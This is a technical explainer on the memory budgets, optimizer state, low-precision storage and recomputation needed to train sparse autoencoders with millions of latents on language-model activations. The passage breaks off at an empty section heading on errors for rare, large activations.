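# Memory and multi-accelerator sharding for sparse autoencoders with millions of latents

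## Sparse autoencoders and the hardware that trains them

A sparse autoencoder, or dictionary, is a neural network with one hidden layer that rebuilds a language model's internal activations from learned directions. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it represents every token as a vector of d numbers, the activation vector. A single entry of that vector rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. The autoencoder rewrites the vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a much larger set, in the hope that each direction will stand for one recognizable thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a coding error. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use these directions to see which concepts are present at a given point in a model, and sometimes to steer the model by increasing or decreasing a direction's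 weight.

The largest sparse autoencoders have millions of latents. At that size, an autoencoder can have more parameters than the language model being studied, even though it has only one hidden layer. Training it takes several times as much memory as storing its parameters.

### The encoder and the decoder

Let x be the activation vector of one token, with length d. The hidden layer has n units, the latents, and each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, both also of length d. In a form close to the one that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, use, the network computes

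a = W_enc x + b_enc

z = σ(a)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc is an n × d matrix whose rows are the encoder vectors, W_dec is a d × n matrix whose columns are the decoder vectors, and the two b's are learned biases. The first line takes the dot product of x with every encoder vector to give n pre-activations. The second applies a sparsity rule σ, which sets nearly all of them to zero. The third multiplies each nonzero latent's decoder vector by the latent's value and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared distance between x and x̂ over a batch of B tokens at a time. Lieberum and colleagues used B = 4,096.

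Only a small number of latents, k, survive for each token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that k averaged below 300 for dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The encoder therefore has to do much more work than the decoder. It must multiply x by all n vectors to determine which latents survive, while the decoder needs only k columns of its matrix. With n at about a million and k at 64, the decoder needs about six columns in every hundred thousand.

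### Three sparsity rules

TopK keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this rule in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) for a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. It replaced an older method, still used by Templeton and colleagues, which zeroes negative values and adds a penalty on the size of the active ones. TopK doesn't need the penalty because the experimenter chooses k. Its drawback is that every token gets the same k, regardless of how much its activation vector contains.

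BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, pool the latent activations of all B tokens in a batch and keep the B × k largest, so k becomes the average number per token. In one of their dictionaries, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. Whether a latent stays active therefore depends on the other tokens in the batch. This is tolerable during training but inconvenient afterwards, so for inference they switch to one fixed threshold for all latents, estimated by averaging the smallest value kept in each of many batches. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the same switch.

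JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent along with the weights. It leaves pre-activations above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The number of active latents can vary, so the training objective includes a penalty to keep it low. Bussmann and colleagues object that reaching a chosen sparsity this way requires a compute-intensive search over penalty strengths. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reduces the need for this search by using a penalty centered on a target number of active latents.

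TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU can keep different latents from the same pre-activations. In an example with two tokens, four latents and k = 2, the pre-activations are 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 for the first token and 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.1 for the second. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first token and 2 and 1 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both tokens, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. JumpReLU with latent thresholds of 4.5, 0.9, 2.5 and 0.3 keeps all four values from the first token and only the 1 from the second.

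JumpReLU handles each latent independently. TopK has to rank the n values for each token, and BatchTopK has to rank all B × n values in the batch, so both require communication between chips when the latents are split across several of them.

### Counting the parameters

The encoder and decoder matrices each have n × d entries, so a sparse autoencoder has about 2 × n × d parameters. The biases add n + d more, and JumpReLU adds n thresholds. For a million latents on a small model, the biases and thresholds total about two million parameters, less than 0.05% of the total.

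Lieberum and colleagues released dictionaries of 2^20 (1,048,576) latents for two open Google DeepMind models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. McDougall and colleagues did the same for Gemma 3 27B. The parameter counts of the language models below come from *Gemma 2* (2024) and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). They include the embedding tables that turn tokens into vectors, but the Gemma 3 count excludes a separate image encoder of 417 million parameters.

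| Model studied | d | Latents n | Autoencoder parameters, 2nd | Model parameters | Autoencoder ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 2^20 | 4.83 billion | 2.61 billion | 1.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 2^20 | 7.52 billion | 9.24 billion | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 2^20 | 11.27 billion | 27.02 billion | 0.42 |
| GPT-4 | not published | 16 million | 32 million × d | not published | unknown |
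| Claude 3 Sonnet | not published | 2^25 | 67 million × d | not published | unknown |

The dictionary for Gemma 2 2B is nearly twice the size of the model, though it covers only one of the model's 26 layers. It has 455 latents for every dimension of the activation vector. At a fixed n, the ratio of dictionary size to model size falls as models grow, because the dictionary grows only in proportion to d, while the model also gains layers and wider matrices. The two largest dictionaries don't follow this trend because they have far more latents. If Claude 3 Sonnet had the same d as Gemma 3 27B, which is only an assumption, its 2^25 latents would take about 361 billion parameters.

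### Why so many latents

Many interpretability researchers think that a language model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, by using directions that are almost perpendicular to each other. If so, a dictionary must be much wider than d to list them all. Templeton and colleagues found a group of latents about earthquakes in their dictionaries of 4 million and 34 million latents that had no counterpart in their dictionary of 1 million. Even the widest had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet can list every one. Whether a concept gets its own latent seems to depend on how often it appears. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one over the number of working latents, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need roughly a billion working latents. Gao and colleagues found that their measures of latent quality, which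 include how well single latents match 61 known classification tasks, generally improve with n. They also found that larger models need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error.

Not every added latent is useful, though. In Templeton and colleagues' widest dictionary, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they never activated over a sample of ten million tokens. This seems to be more a fault of training than of width, since Gao and colleagues had only 7% dead at 16 million latents after changing the initialization and adding a second loss term for dead latents. Splitting, where one latent becomes several more specific ones in a wider dictionary, is harder to blame on training. One San Francisco latent in a dictionary of a million became two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such splitting could reflect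 real structure in the model or merely improve the training objective. The same work discusses absorption, where the latent for a general concept fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. In one broad comparison of dictionaries, the average absorption rate rose with width and reached about 0.35.

Reconstruction error cannot settle the matter. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every vector with a single latent by having a direction for each, but would reveal nothing. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a similar limit, in which one latent per data point is an optimal solution.

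Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show how widening a dictionary could fail to find many new features even at finite sizes. Some features may be continuous, like positions around a circle, and a dictionary can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with ever narrower latents. If that lowers the loss more than learning the next rare concept would, the new latents go to the common circle instead. In their simulation with one such feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. They leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way, and in some of their toy cases, where points also varied in distance from the center, the covering stopped early. The earthquake and borough examples are good reason to think that greater width helps, but nobody can yet measure well how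 much each extra million latents adds. McDougall and colleagues still list splitting as an open problem and say that the field has no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality.

### Memory, Adam and communication

An accelerator is a GPU or TPU chip with its own memory, separate from the host computer's main memory. The chip can compute quickly only on data in its own memory, so data in main memory must first be copied there in a host-to-device transfer. NVIDIA's H200 GPU has about 141 GB of memory. A single GPU is ample for training autoencoders of moderate width. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), for example, trains BatchTopK autoencoders with 131,072 latents, an eighth of 2^20, on one GPU each.

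Training fills that memory with more than weights. Each step runs a batch through the autoencoder, measures the error, and works backwards to a gradient g, which holds one number per parameter and gives the direction in which that parameter should move. Most dictionary training then hands the gradient to Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages, or moments, for every parameter:

m ← β1 m + (1 − β1) g

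v ← β2 v + (1 − β2) g²

The first moment, m, averages recent gradients to smooth out the noise between batches. The second moment, v, averages their squares to track how large the parameter's gradients usually are. Adam moves each parameter by an amount roughly proportional to m / √v, so a parameter with small gradients still moves by a useful amount. It also adds a small constant to prevent division by zero and corrects for the first steps, when both averages are still close to their starting value of zero. The two moments make up the optimizer state, which for the Gemma 2 2B dictionary adds 9.66 billion numbers to the 4.83 billion weights. Lieberum and colleagues set β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.999. With β1 at zero, the first moment is just the current gradient, so an implementation could avoid storing it.

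When a dictionary doesn't fit on one accelerator, or one accelerator is too slow, several have to share the work and exchange results. Two standard exchanges, called collectives, recur throughout. An all-reduce sums a tensor (an array of numbers) over all the accelerators and gives each of them the sum. An all-gather gives every accelerator the pieces that all the others hold. If four accelerators start with the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8), each ends up with (16, 20) after an all-reduce, or (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8) after an all-gather. The all-gather result takes more memory because each accelerator now holds four times as many numbers as it started with, while an all-reduce leaves that count unchanged.

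In data parallelism, each of D replicas holds the same weights and processes a different part of the batch. In tensor parallelism, each of T accelerators holds one part of the weights, called a shard, and processes the same tokens as the others in its group. For a sparse autoencoder, the shard is usually a slice of the latents. With T = 4, each accelerator would hold 262,144 of the 2^20 latents for Gemma 2 2B, or 1.21 billion parameters. A training run can use both methods. For example, Google DeepMind trained the Gemma 2 9B language model itself on 4,096 chips, with 1,024 replicas of four chips each.

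## How much memory a dictionary needs during training

Whether a dictionary needs more than one accelerator depends on the peak memory of a training step, which is the most memory in use at any moment during the step. Most of it goes to arrays with one number per parameter, which grow with n × d, and arrays with one number per token-latent pair, which grow with B × n. Sizes below are in GiB (2^30 bytes), which are about 7% larger than GB (10^9 bytes).

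### Copies of the parameters

A 32-bit number occupies 4 bytes. Training with Adam stores a weight, a gradient and two moments for each parameter, so 32-bit training takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 32 × n × d bytes for the whole dictionary. The weights and moments stay in memory for the entire run. The gradient exists only from the backward pass to the update, but then it takes as much memory as the weights.

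Much of that gradient is zero in a wide dictionary. Under TopK, a latent receives a gradient from the reconstruction error only if some token in the batch activated it, and B tokens can activate at most B × k different latents. With B = 4,096 and k = 100, the limit is 409,600 latents, or 39% of 2^20. Standard training code still allocates memory for every gradient entry. Adam also updates the moments of the inactive latents, because both running averages shrink when the gradient is zero.

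Some runs keep a fifth copy, a moving average of the weights. Gao and colleagues did this in all their experiments, setting the average after each step to 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times the current weights. This let them use slightly higher learning rates. They describe the overhead as low, which is true of the computation, but a 32-bit average raises the total memory from 16 to 20 bytes per parameter. The average can't replace the working weights, because the next step needs those to compute its gradient. It could be stored in main memory, since neither the forward nor the backward pass uses it, but each update would then require copying the weights off the accelerator.

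Mixed-precision training, the usual way to halve precision, does not reduce this part of the memory use. The forward and backward passes use 16-bit weights, but the optimizer keeps a separate 32-bit copy, the master weights. Without that copy, rounding would erase small updates. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, count 2 bytes for the working weight, 2 for the gradient, 4 for the master weight and 8 for the two moments. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, the same as in full 32-bit training. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same convention. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) counts 18 bytes, with 6 for the working weight and gradient together, which would be consistent with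 a 32-bit gradient.

Using fewer than 16 bytes requires storing the master weights or the moments less precisely. *M+Adam* (2026) drops the 32-bit master weights and keeps the optimizer state in 16 bits, for a total of 9 or 10 bytes. Most of the saving comes from the 16-bit state, because the method adds a third state array that offsets the memory saved by dropping the master weights.

| Scheme | Weights | Gradient | Separate master weights | Optimizer state | Averaged copy | Bytes per parameter | 4.83 billion parameters |
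|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 4 | 4 | – | 8 | – | 16 | 72 GiB |
| 32-bit with averaged copy | 4 | 4 | – | 8 | 4 | 20 | 90 GiB |
| Mixed precision, 16-bit gradient | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | – | 16 | 72 GiB |
| Mixed precision, 32-bit gradient | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | – | 18 | 81 GiB |
| M+Adam, 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 | – | 6 | – | 10 | 45 GiB |
| M+Adam, 8-bit weights | 1 | 2 | – | 6 | – | 9 | 40.5 GiB |

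These conventions come from work on language models. Dictionary training has often used 32-bit precision. Lieberum and colleagues used it throughout, and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) used it for the dictionaries' parameters and optimizer state but stored activations in bfloat16.

### A worked example with 2^20 latents

The widest dictionaries that Lieberum and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B have n = 2^20 and d = 2,304, and their training used a batch size of B = 4,096. At 4 bytes per number, the 4.83 billion numbers in the two matrices take 18 GiB, and the 4,096 × 2^20 ≈ 4.29 billion pre-activations of one batch take another 16 GiB.

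| Item | Bytes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8nd | 18 GiB |
| Gradient | 8nd | 18 GiB |
| First moment | 8nd | 18 GiB |
| Second moment | 8nd | 18 GiB |
| Pre-activations | 4Bn | 16 GiB |
| Biases and thresholds, with gradients and moments | 16(2n + d) | 0.03 GiB |
| Input batch, reconstruction and error | 12Bd | 0.11 GiB |
| Total | | 88.1 GiB |

An averaged copy would bring the total to 106 GiB. The 80 GB NVIDIA H100 GPU has 79.18 GiB of usable memory, according to chanind-goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a set of measurements from the interpretability company Goodfire. Training the dictionary therefore doesn't fit on one H100 even without the averaged copy, although the weights alone would fill less than a quarter of its memory. Conventional mixed precision halves the pre-activations to 8 GiB but leaves the other 72 GiB unchanged, so the total is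 still about 1 GiB too large.

The 88 GiB figure assumes that the gradient and the pre-activations are in memory together. An implementation could lower the peak to about 72 GiB by selecting each token's top k and discarding the other pre-activations before allocating the gradient. That would leave 7 GiB for everything else, which is very little in practice. In chanind-goodfire's tests, 32-bit training at this width did not fit on an H100 even when the code recomputed its widest arrays in blocks.

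### Pre-activations and the batch size

Both large terms are proportional to n, so it is convenient to work out the cost of a single latent. In 32-bit training this is about

32d + 4B bytes.

For the example, that gives 73,728 + 16,384 = 90,112 bytes, or 88 KiB per latent. The parameter-related memory per latent depends only on the model being studied, and the pre-activation memory only on the batch, so the two are equal at B = 8d however many latents there are. For d = 2,304, that is 18,432 tokens, and larger batches make the pre-activations the larger part. Keeping an averaged copy of the parameters raises the threshold to 10d, or 23,040 tokens. Mixed precision with 16 bytes per parameter and 2-byte pre-activations raises it to 16d, or 36,864 tokens.

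Lieberum and colleagues' batch of 4,096 tokens is well below all of these. Gao and colleagues used 131,072 tokens for most of their experiments, because larger batches allow more parallelism. If one copy of the example dictionary processed that many tokens at once, the pre-activations would take 512 GiB, compared with 90 GiB for five copies of the parameters. For GPT-4, whose d is unpublished, five 32-bit copies of the parameters would take more memory than the pre-activations of such a batch only if d exceeded 13,107. This fits Gao and colleagues' remark that, in practice, "the pre-activations are much of the memory."

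The relevant B is the number of tokens that one copy of the dictionary processes at a time, which can be much smaller than the batch used for each update. In *Beyond Token Scale*, eight processes share a batch of 32,000 tokens, so each handles 4,000. A single copy can get a similar benefit from gradient accumulation, where it processes several micro-batches in turn, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accumulated gradients over four micro-batches of 8,192 tokens to train a cross-layer transcoder. This relative of the sparse autoencoder reads each layer of a model and predicts the outputs of the MLP blocks (the parts that process each token separately) in that layer and later ones. With 32,768 latents in each of 36 layers and 4 bytes per pre-activation, the pre-activations take 36 GiB for a micro-batch and would take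 144 GiB for the full batch. Accumulation doesn't change the n × d term, and it requires keeping the gradient in memory between micro-batches.

Cross-layer dictionaries also reach the crossover at a much larger batch size. Each latent has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to, so the parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, as McDougall and colleagues point out, while the pre-activations grow only linearly. For a transcoder covering L layers, the two terms are equal when B = 2d(L + 3). This is 8d for one layer but 78d for the 36 layers in Zhuo and colleagues' model, so parameter-related memory is the larger term there at any ordinary batch size.

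Measured peaks can be far above these totals, so the single pre-activation array is best treated as a minimum. At 262,144 latents, with the same d and B as in the example, the formula gives 18 GiB for the parameters and 4 GiB for the pre-activations, but chanind-goodfire measured a peak of 49.57 GiB for 32-bit training. If arrays of B × n numbers account for all of the difference, nearly eight of them existed at once. That is plausible for a straightforward BatchTopK step, which may hold the pre-activations, a rectified version, a version rescaled by the decoder norms, the sparse result and several gradients, all at full width. With c such arrays, the cost per latent becomes 32d + 4cB, and the crossover falls to 8d/c. At c = 8 the crossover is 2,304 tokens, so even at a batch of 4,096 the B × n term would account for most of the peak.

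### The effect of k

Raising k hardly changes the memory needed for training. The encoder computes all B × n pre-activations whatever k is, and Adam keeps moments for every parameter, including those of inactive latents. Only the steps after selection depend on k. Storing the selected values and their positions, at 4 bytes each, takes 1 MiB for the example batch when k = 32 and 16 MiB when k = 512.

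The saving requires code that avoids storing the zeros. A dense implementation puts the surviving values back into an array of B × n numbers, mostly zeros, and computes gradients of the same shape. Each of these arrays takes 16 GiB in the example. Sparse kernels are low-level routines that compute only at the selected positions, so they don't need these arrays.

Even sparse code can need a lot of memory at large k if it makes unnecessary copies of decoder vectors. One method that Zhuo and colleagues tested gathers the decoder vectors of all active latents before adding them up, so it needs a temporary array of B × k × d numbers. In the example, that array would take 1.1 GiB at k = 32 and 18 GiB at k = 512, as much as another full copy of the parameters. Zhuo and colleagues avoided the array with a routine that looks up, scales and sums the vectors in one operation. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit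 and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of routine for cross-layer transcoders.

### Temporary buffers

Training code also creates short-lived arrays during a step, which can be very large in a model with only two large matrices. Rajbhandari and colleagues note that many systems copy all gradients into a single flat buffer before summing them across accelerators or computing their norm (the overall length of the gradient vector). For the example dictionary, such a buffer would take 18 GiB in 32-bit precision. Gao and colleagues needed the norm to clip large gradients and keep training stable in their GPT-4 runs. An implementation can compute the norm without the buffer by summing the squared gradients one matrix at a time.

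Gao and colleagues and Lieberum and colleagues both keep every decoder vector at length 1 and, before each update, remove the part of its gradient that points along the vector. Doing this for the whole decoder at once could create another array of n × d numbers, or 9 GiB, but doing it one block of latents at a time needs almost no extra memory.

One of chanind-goodfire's runs stored Adam's moments in 4 bits each, which should have saved memory, but the optimizer library expanded both to 32 bits during every update. The measured peak was 36.07 GiB above what the stored moments alone would predict, close to the 36.02 GiB that two 32-bit moments take for 4.83 billion parameters.

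Fragmentation also makes some memory unusable. An array usually needs one continuous stretch of memory, and a program that keeps creating and deleting arrays of different sizes can leave free memory only in scattered gaps. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw training runs on very large models fail, in extreme cases, with more than 30% of memory still free. The planning model in *RPEG* (2026), a system for training language models, sets aside a fraction of each GPU's memory for fragmentation, communication workspace and the memory allocator's reserves. A dictionary's memory budget needs a similar margin, though fragmentation may be less severe when every step uses the same few large arrays.

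### Adam without its first moment

Lieberum and colleagues set β1 = 0, which makes the first moment m equal to the current gradient and could remove one of the four parameter-sized arrays. The correction for early steps leaves m unchanged, because it divides m by 1 − β1^t at step t, and that divisor is always 1 when β1 = 0. Of the two moments, only the second has to be kept from one step to the next.

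This would cut 32-bit training from 16 to 12 bytes per parameter. The example's parameter-related memory would fall from 72 to 54 GiB, and its total from 88 to 70 GiB, which is below the capacity of an 80 GB H100. But the remaining 9 GiB would not hold a second B × n array, so the code would still have to limit its memory use elsewhere.

Lieberum and colleagues give the optimizer settings and hardware but don't say which arrays the optimizer stored, so it's unclear whether they dropped the first moment. McDougall and colleagues kept β1 = 0 for the later Gemma 3 dictionaries and also don't mention any memory saving. β1 = 0 alone is weak evidence that the first moment was dropped, because general-purpose implementations of Adam typically allocate both moments whatever the value of β1.

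It is also unclear how much quality other projects would lose by setting β1 to zero. Gao and colleagues used β1 = 0.9 and found no major benefit from tuning it, but they don't list the values they tried. If zero works about as well, it is one of the least harmful ways to save memory, because it leaves the precision of every remaining number unchanged.

### Running a finished dictionary

After training, the dictionary no longer needs its gradient or moments. If the run kept an averaged copy of the weights, that copy can replace the working weights. In the example, the remaining weights take 18 GiB in 32-bit precision or 9 GiB in 16-bit. Gemma 2 2B takes about 5 GiB in 16-bit precision, so one 24 GB GPU can hold both the model and the dictionary.

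The pre-activations also become much easier to manage. The batch size no longer affects learning, so users can choose one that fits in memory. One token needs 4 MiB of 32-bit pre-activations, and 256 tokens need 1 GiB. The code can also process the latents in blocks. These blocks are independent with JumpReLU or with BatchTopK's fixed inference threshold. With TopK, the code only has to keep the k largest values found so far for each token.

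Many uses need only half of the weights. To find the texts that activate each latent, a researcher needs only the encoder, which takes up 9 GiB in 32-bit precision for the example. Draye and colleagues split this work across GPUs when they collect examples for labelling latents. Each worker keeps a subset of the encoder vectors on its GPU, computes their activations on a stream of around 10 million tokens, and saves only the strongest. The workers don't need to exchange results until they finish, when the program merges their records into one database.

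## Fitting a million latents on one GPU with low precision and recomputation

In 32-bit precision, the dictionary of 2^20 latents for Gemma 2 2B needs about 88 GiB, but an 80 GB H100 has only 79 GiB. chanind-goodfire trained a dictionary of this size on one H100 by storing most numbers in fewer bits and recomputing the largest intermediate arrays instead of keeping them. In the same study, chanind-goodfire also measured how much the lower precision reduced quality.

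The quality comparison used smaller BatchTopK dictionaries, with 32,768 latents and k = 100. Each was trained on 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, in batches of 4,096. Some were trained on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B (d = 2,304) and others on activations from layer 18 of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-3B (d = 2,048). Eleven recipes varied the precision of the weights, the matrix multiplications and Adam's moments. All the low-precision recipes kept a few small, sensitive quantities, such as the biases and decoder vector norms, in 32 bits.

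### How rounding loses an update

The 16-bit format in these recipes is bfloat16. Adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 in bfloat16 leaves it at 1, because the sum is rounded to the nearest bfloat16 value. After 100 such updates the weight is still 1, whereas in 32-bit precision it would be 1.3.

Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighboring values at random, with the closer one more likely. In the example, 1.003 rounds up to 1.0078, the next value after 1, with probability 0.003 / 0.0078, or 38%, and down to 1 with probability 62%. The average result is exactly 1.003. After 100 steps, the weight is typically within about 0.04 of 1.3.

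gau-nernst (2024), in *Add BF16 stochastic rounding option for optimizers*, added this method to torchao, the low-precision library that chanind-goodfire later used. In a language-model test with a deliberately small learning rate, 16-bit weights with stochastic rounding matched the loss curve of a run with 32-bit weights.

Adam's moments can get stuck in the same way. With β2 = 0.999, a zero gradient should shrink the second moment v by 0.1%. But the next bfloat16 value below 1 is 0.9961, so if v is 1, 0.999 rounds back to 1 and v never shrinks. Adam divides by √v, so the parameter's steps stay too small. NVIDIA's *Mixed-Precision Training* guide warns that this loss of small updates makes 16-bit moments fragile in long language-model runs.

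Rounding errors in a running average also build up, because each step starts from the rounded result of the last. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BReD*, write the accumulated error as

e(t+1) = β e(t) + ε(t+1),

where ε is the new rounding error. If ε has an average of b, the accumulated error settles at b / (1 − β), which is 10b for β = 0.9 and 1,000b for β = 0.999. If ε averages zero but has a standard deviation of σ, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of only about 22σ at β = 0.999. A small bias can therefore do more damage than larger random noise. In a language model with 120 million parameters, Zhan and colleagues found that nearest rounding made the second moment drift as the formula predicts, while stochastic rounding kept the average error near zero.

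### Storing the moments in 8 bits

Eight bits can represent only 256 different values, so those values need to suit the numbers being stored. *8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) divides each moment array into blocks of 2,048 numbers, scales each block by its largest absolute value, and replaces every number with the closest of 256 unevenly spaced values. An unusually large number therefore reduces precision only in its own block. At each step, the optimizer converts the moments to 32 bits, applies Adam's update and converts them back. It does this element by element in registers, which avoids a full-size 32-bit copy in GPU memory.

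Storing the two moments in 8 bits cuts them from 8 bytes per parameter to about 2. Dettmers and colleagues matched the results of 32-bit moments on tasks that included training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. However, they kept 32-bit moments for the embedding layer, which stores one vector per token, because the uneven frequency of tokens made its training unstable. A dictionary resembles that layer, since most latents are active on only a few tokens, so success with 8-bit moments elsewhere in a language model is weak evidence that they suit dictionaries.

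It is also unclear which numbers chanind-goodfire rounded stochastically. The study describes a switch in the optimizer, but the torchao option that gau-nernst added affects only 16-bit weights. If the study used that option, the optimizer still rounded the 8-bit moments to the nearest value. Stochastic rounding could still have helped by preserving weight updates that inaccurate moments had made too small to survive nearest rounding.

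### Recomputing the latents in blocks

An ordinary training step keeps the pre-activations, and several arrays of the same size, until the backward pass has used them. chanind-goodfire divided the latents into blocks of 65,536, or 16 blocks for 2^20 latents. The code processes one block at a time, discards its large intermediate arrays and recomputes them during the backward pass. One block's pre-activations take 0.5 GiB in 16-bit precision, compared with 8 GiB for the whole dictionary.

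Processing the latents in blocks doesn't change the objective, because BatchTopK still selects from all the latents and tokens in the batch. With 4,096 tokens and k = 100, it keeps the 409,600 largest values. Any value in that set must also be among the 409,600 largest in its own block. A program can therefore go through the blocks one at a time, keeping a running list of the 409,600 largest values, and reach the same selection as ranking everything at once. The reconstruction is a sum over the selected latents, so the program can also compute it block by block.

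Splitting the batch into micro-batches instead would also save memory, but it would change the objective. Each micro-batch would select its own largest values, so values would no longer be ranked across the whole batch.

At 524,288 latents, with 16-bit weights and 8-bit moments, recomputation reduced peak memory from 44.63 to 22.93 GiB and made each step take 1.39 times as long. At 786,432 latents, it reduced the peak from 66.80 to 34.23 GiB at 1.31 times the step time. If the gradients were also 16-bit, these peaks imply that the ordinary step held nearly eight arrays of B × n numbers at once and the recomputed step held a little over two, so further savings may be possible.

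### Memory and speed at a million latents

Low precision on its own reduces both memory use and step time. At 262,144 latents, where 32-bit training still fits without recomputation, switching to 16-bit weights and 8-bit moments cut peak memory from 49.57 to 22.46 GiB and step time from 0.179 to 0.127 seconds.

Every recipe needs recomputation at 2^20 latents. The table gives peak memory and step time at that width, without the language model on the GPU. The last column gives the reconstruction error on a class of rare, large inputs as a multiple of the error with full precision. Its values come from the dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

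| Recipe | Peak memory | Seconds per step | Rare-token error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit throughout | does not fit | – | 1.00 |
| 16-bit weights, 32-bit moments | – | – | 0.99* |
| 8-bit multiplication, one scale per matrix | – | – | 0.98* |
| 8-bit multiplication, one scale per row | – | – | 1.03* |
| The same with a higher-precision gradient | – | – | 1.05* |
| 16-bit weights and moments | 54.38 GiB | 0.801 | 1.22* |
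| 16-bit weights, 8-bit integer moments | 45.54 GiB | 0.802 | 23.46 |
| The same with stochastic rounding | 45.54 GiB | 0.815 | 2.10 |
| 8-bit multiplication, 8-bit integer moments | 45.54 GiB | 0.843 | 30.91 |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit floating-point moments | 45.51 GiB | 0.761 | 65.68 |
| 16-bit weights, 4-bit moments | 77.25 GiB | 0.987 | 24.41 |

An asterisk marks a single training run, and the other errors are averages over three seeds. A dash means the study gives no figure.

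With recomputation, full precision reached 524,288 latents at a peak of 56.32 GiB. Peak memory grows almost in proportion to width, so 2^20 latents would need about 112 GiB, which is more than an H100 has but within an H200's capacity.

chanind-goodfire also trained the million-latent dictionary with Gemma 2 2B on the same GPU, producing activations as the dictionary needed them. Peak memory was 56.50 GiB and each step took 0.783 seconds. At that speed, 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours. The test lasted only 200 steps, or 819,200 tokens, which is fewer tokens than the dictionary has latents. It shows that training runs at this width, but it can't show whether the resulting dictionary is any good.

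Dictionaries in ordinary single-GPU research have far fewer than a million latents. *Aligned Training* (2026), for example, used one H100 to train dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, each in roughly 13 minutes on 50 million tokens.

### Two reasons that fewer bits saved no memory

At 2^20 latents, 4-bit moments take 4.78 GiB to store and 8-bit moments take 9.14 GiB, but peak memory was almost 32 GiB higher with 4-bit moments. This was because the library made the temporary 32-bit copies described earlier for whole arrays at once instead of a block at a time. Without these copies, the 4-bit peak would be about 41 GiB, only about 4 GiB below the 8-bit peak. A change to the library could avoid these copies, but the quality results give little reason to use 4-bit moments anyway.

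An earlier bug had hidden the memory savings of all eleven recipes by making them run out of memory at the same width. The code combined small 32-bit quantities with the largest 16-bit array, and an operation that mixes the two precisions normally produces a 32-bit result. At 262,144 latents, the decoder norms take only 1 MiB in 32-bit precision, but multiplying the 16-bit pre-activations by them produces an array of 4 GiB instead of 2 GiB. Later arrays computed from that result can also be 32-bit.

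The solution was to compute the small quantities in 32 bits and convert the results to 16 bits before combining them with the large array. This reduced peak memory at the old maximum width from 42.72 to 22.46 GiB and doubled the maximum width chanind-goodfire could train, to 524,288 latents. A memory estimate based only on the precision of the stored weights and moments would not have revealed the problem.

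### Probing scores

Probing tests whether a simple classifier can recognize a property of a text from a few latents. chanind-goodfire used 113 yes-or-no tasks and gave the classifier one, two or five latents. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

Eight-bit moments without stochastic rounding lowered the average score by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen. Full-precision runs that differed only in their random seed varied by 0.0056 and 0.0040, respectively, so neither drop can be distinguished from seed variation. Four-bit moments lowered the average score by 0.0055 on Gemma and 0.0082 on Qwen. Both of these drops were statistically significant because they were consistent across tasks.

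A separate test on Gemma, which changed the model's behavior through the dictionary's latents, also showed no clear harm from 8-bit moments. But these tests can't rule out a small one, because two runs with identical settings differed by 0.0084 in their probing scores, three times the measured effect of 8-bit moments on Gemma.

Matryoshka BatchTopK, another dictionary design, trains several nested dictionaries together. Its probing scores varied much less between seeds, which revealed a small but significant drop of 0.0061 with 8-bit moments. This drop may not matter for work on ordinary text.

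### Errors on rare, large activations

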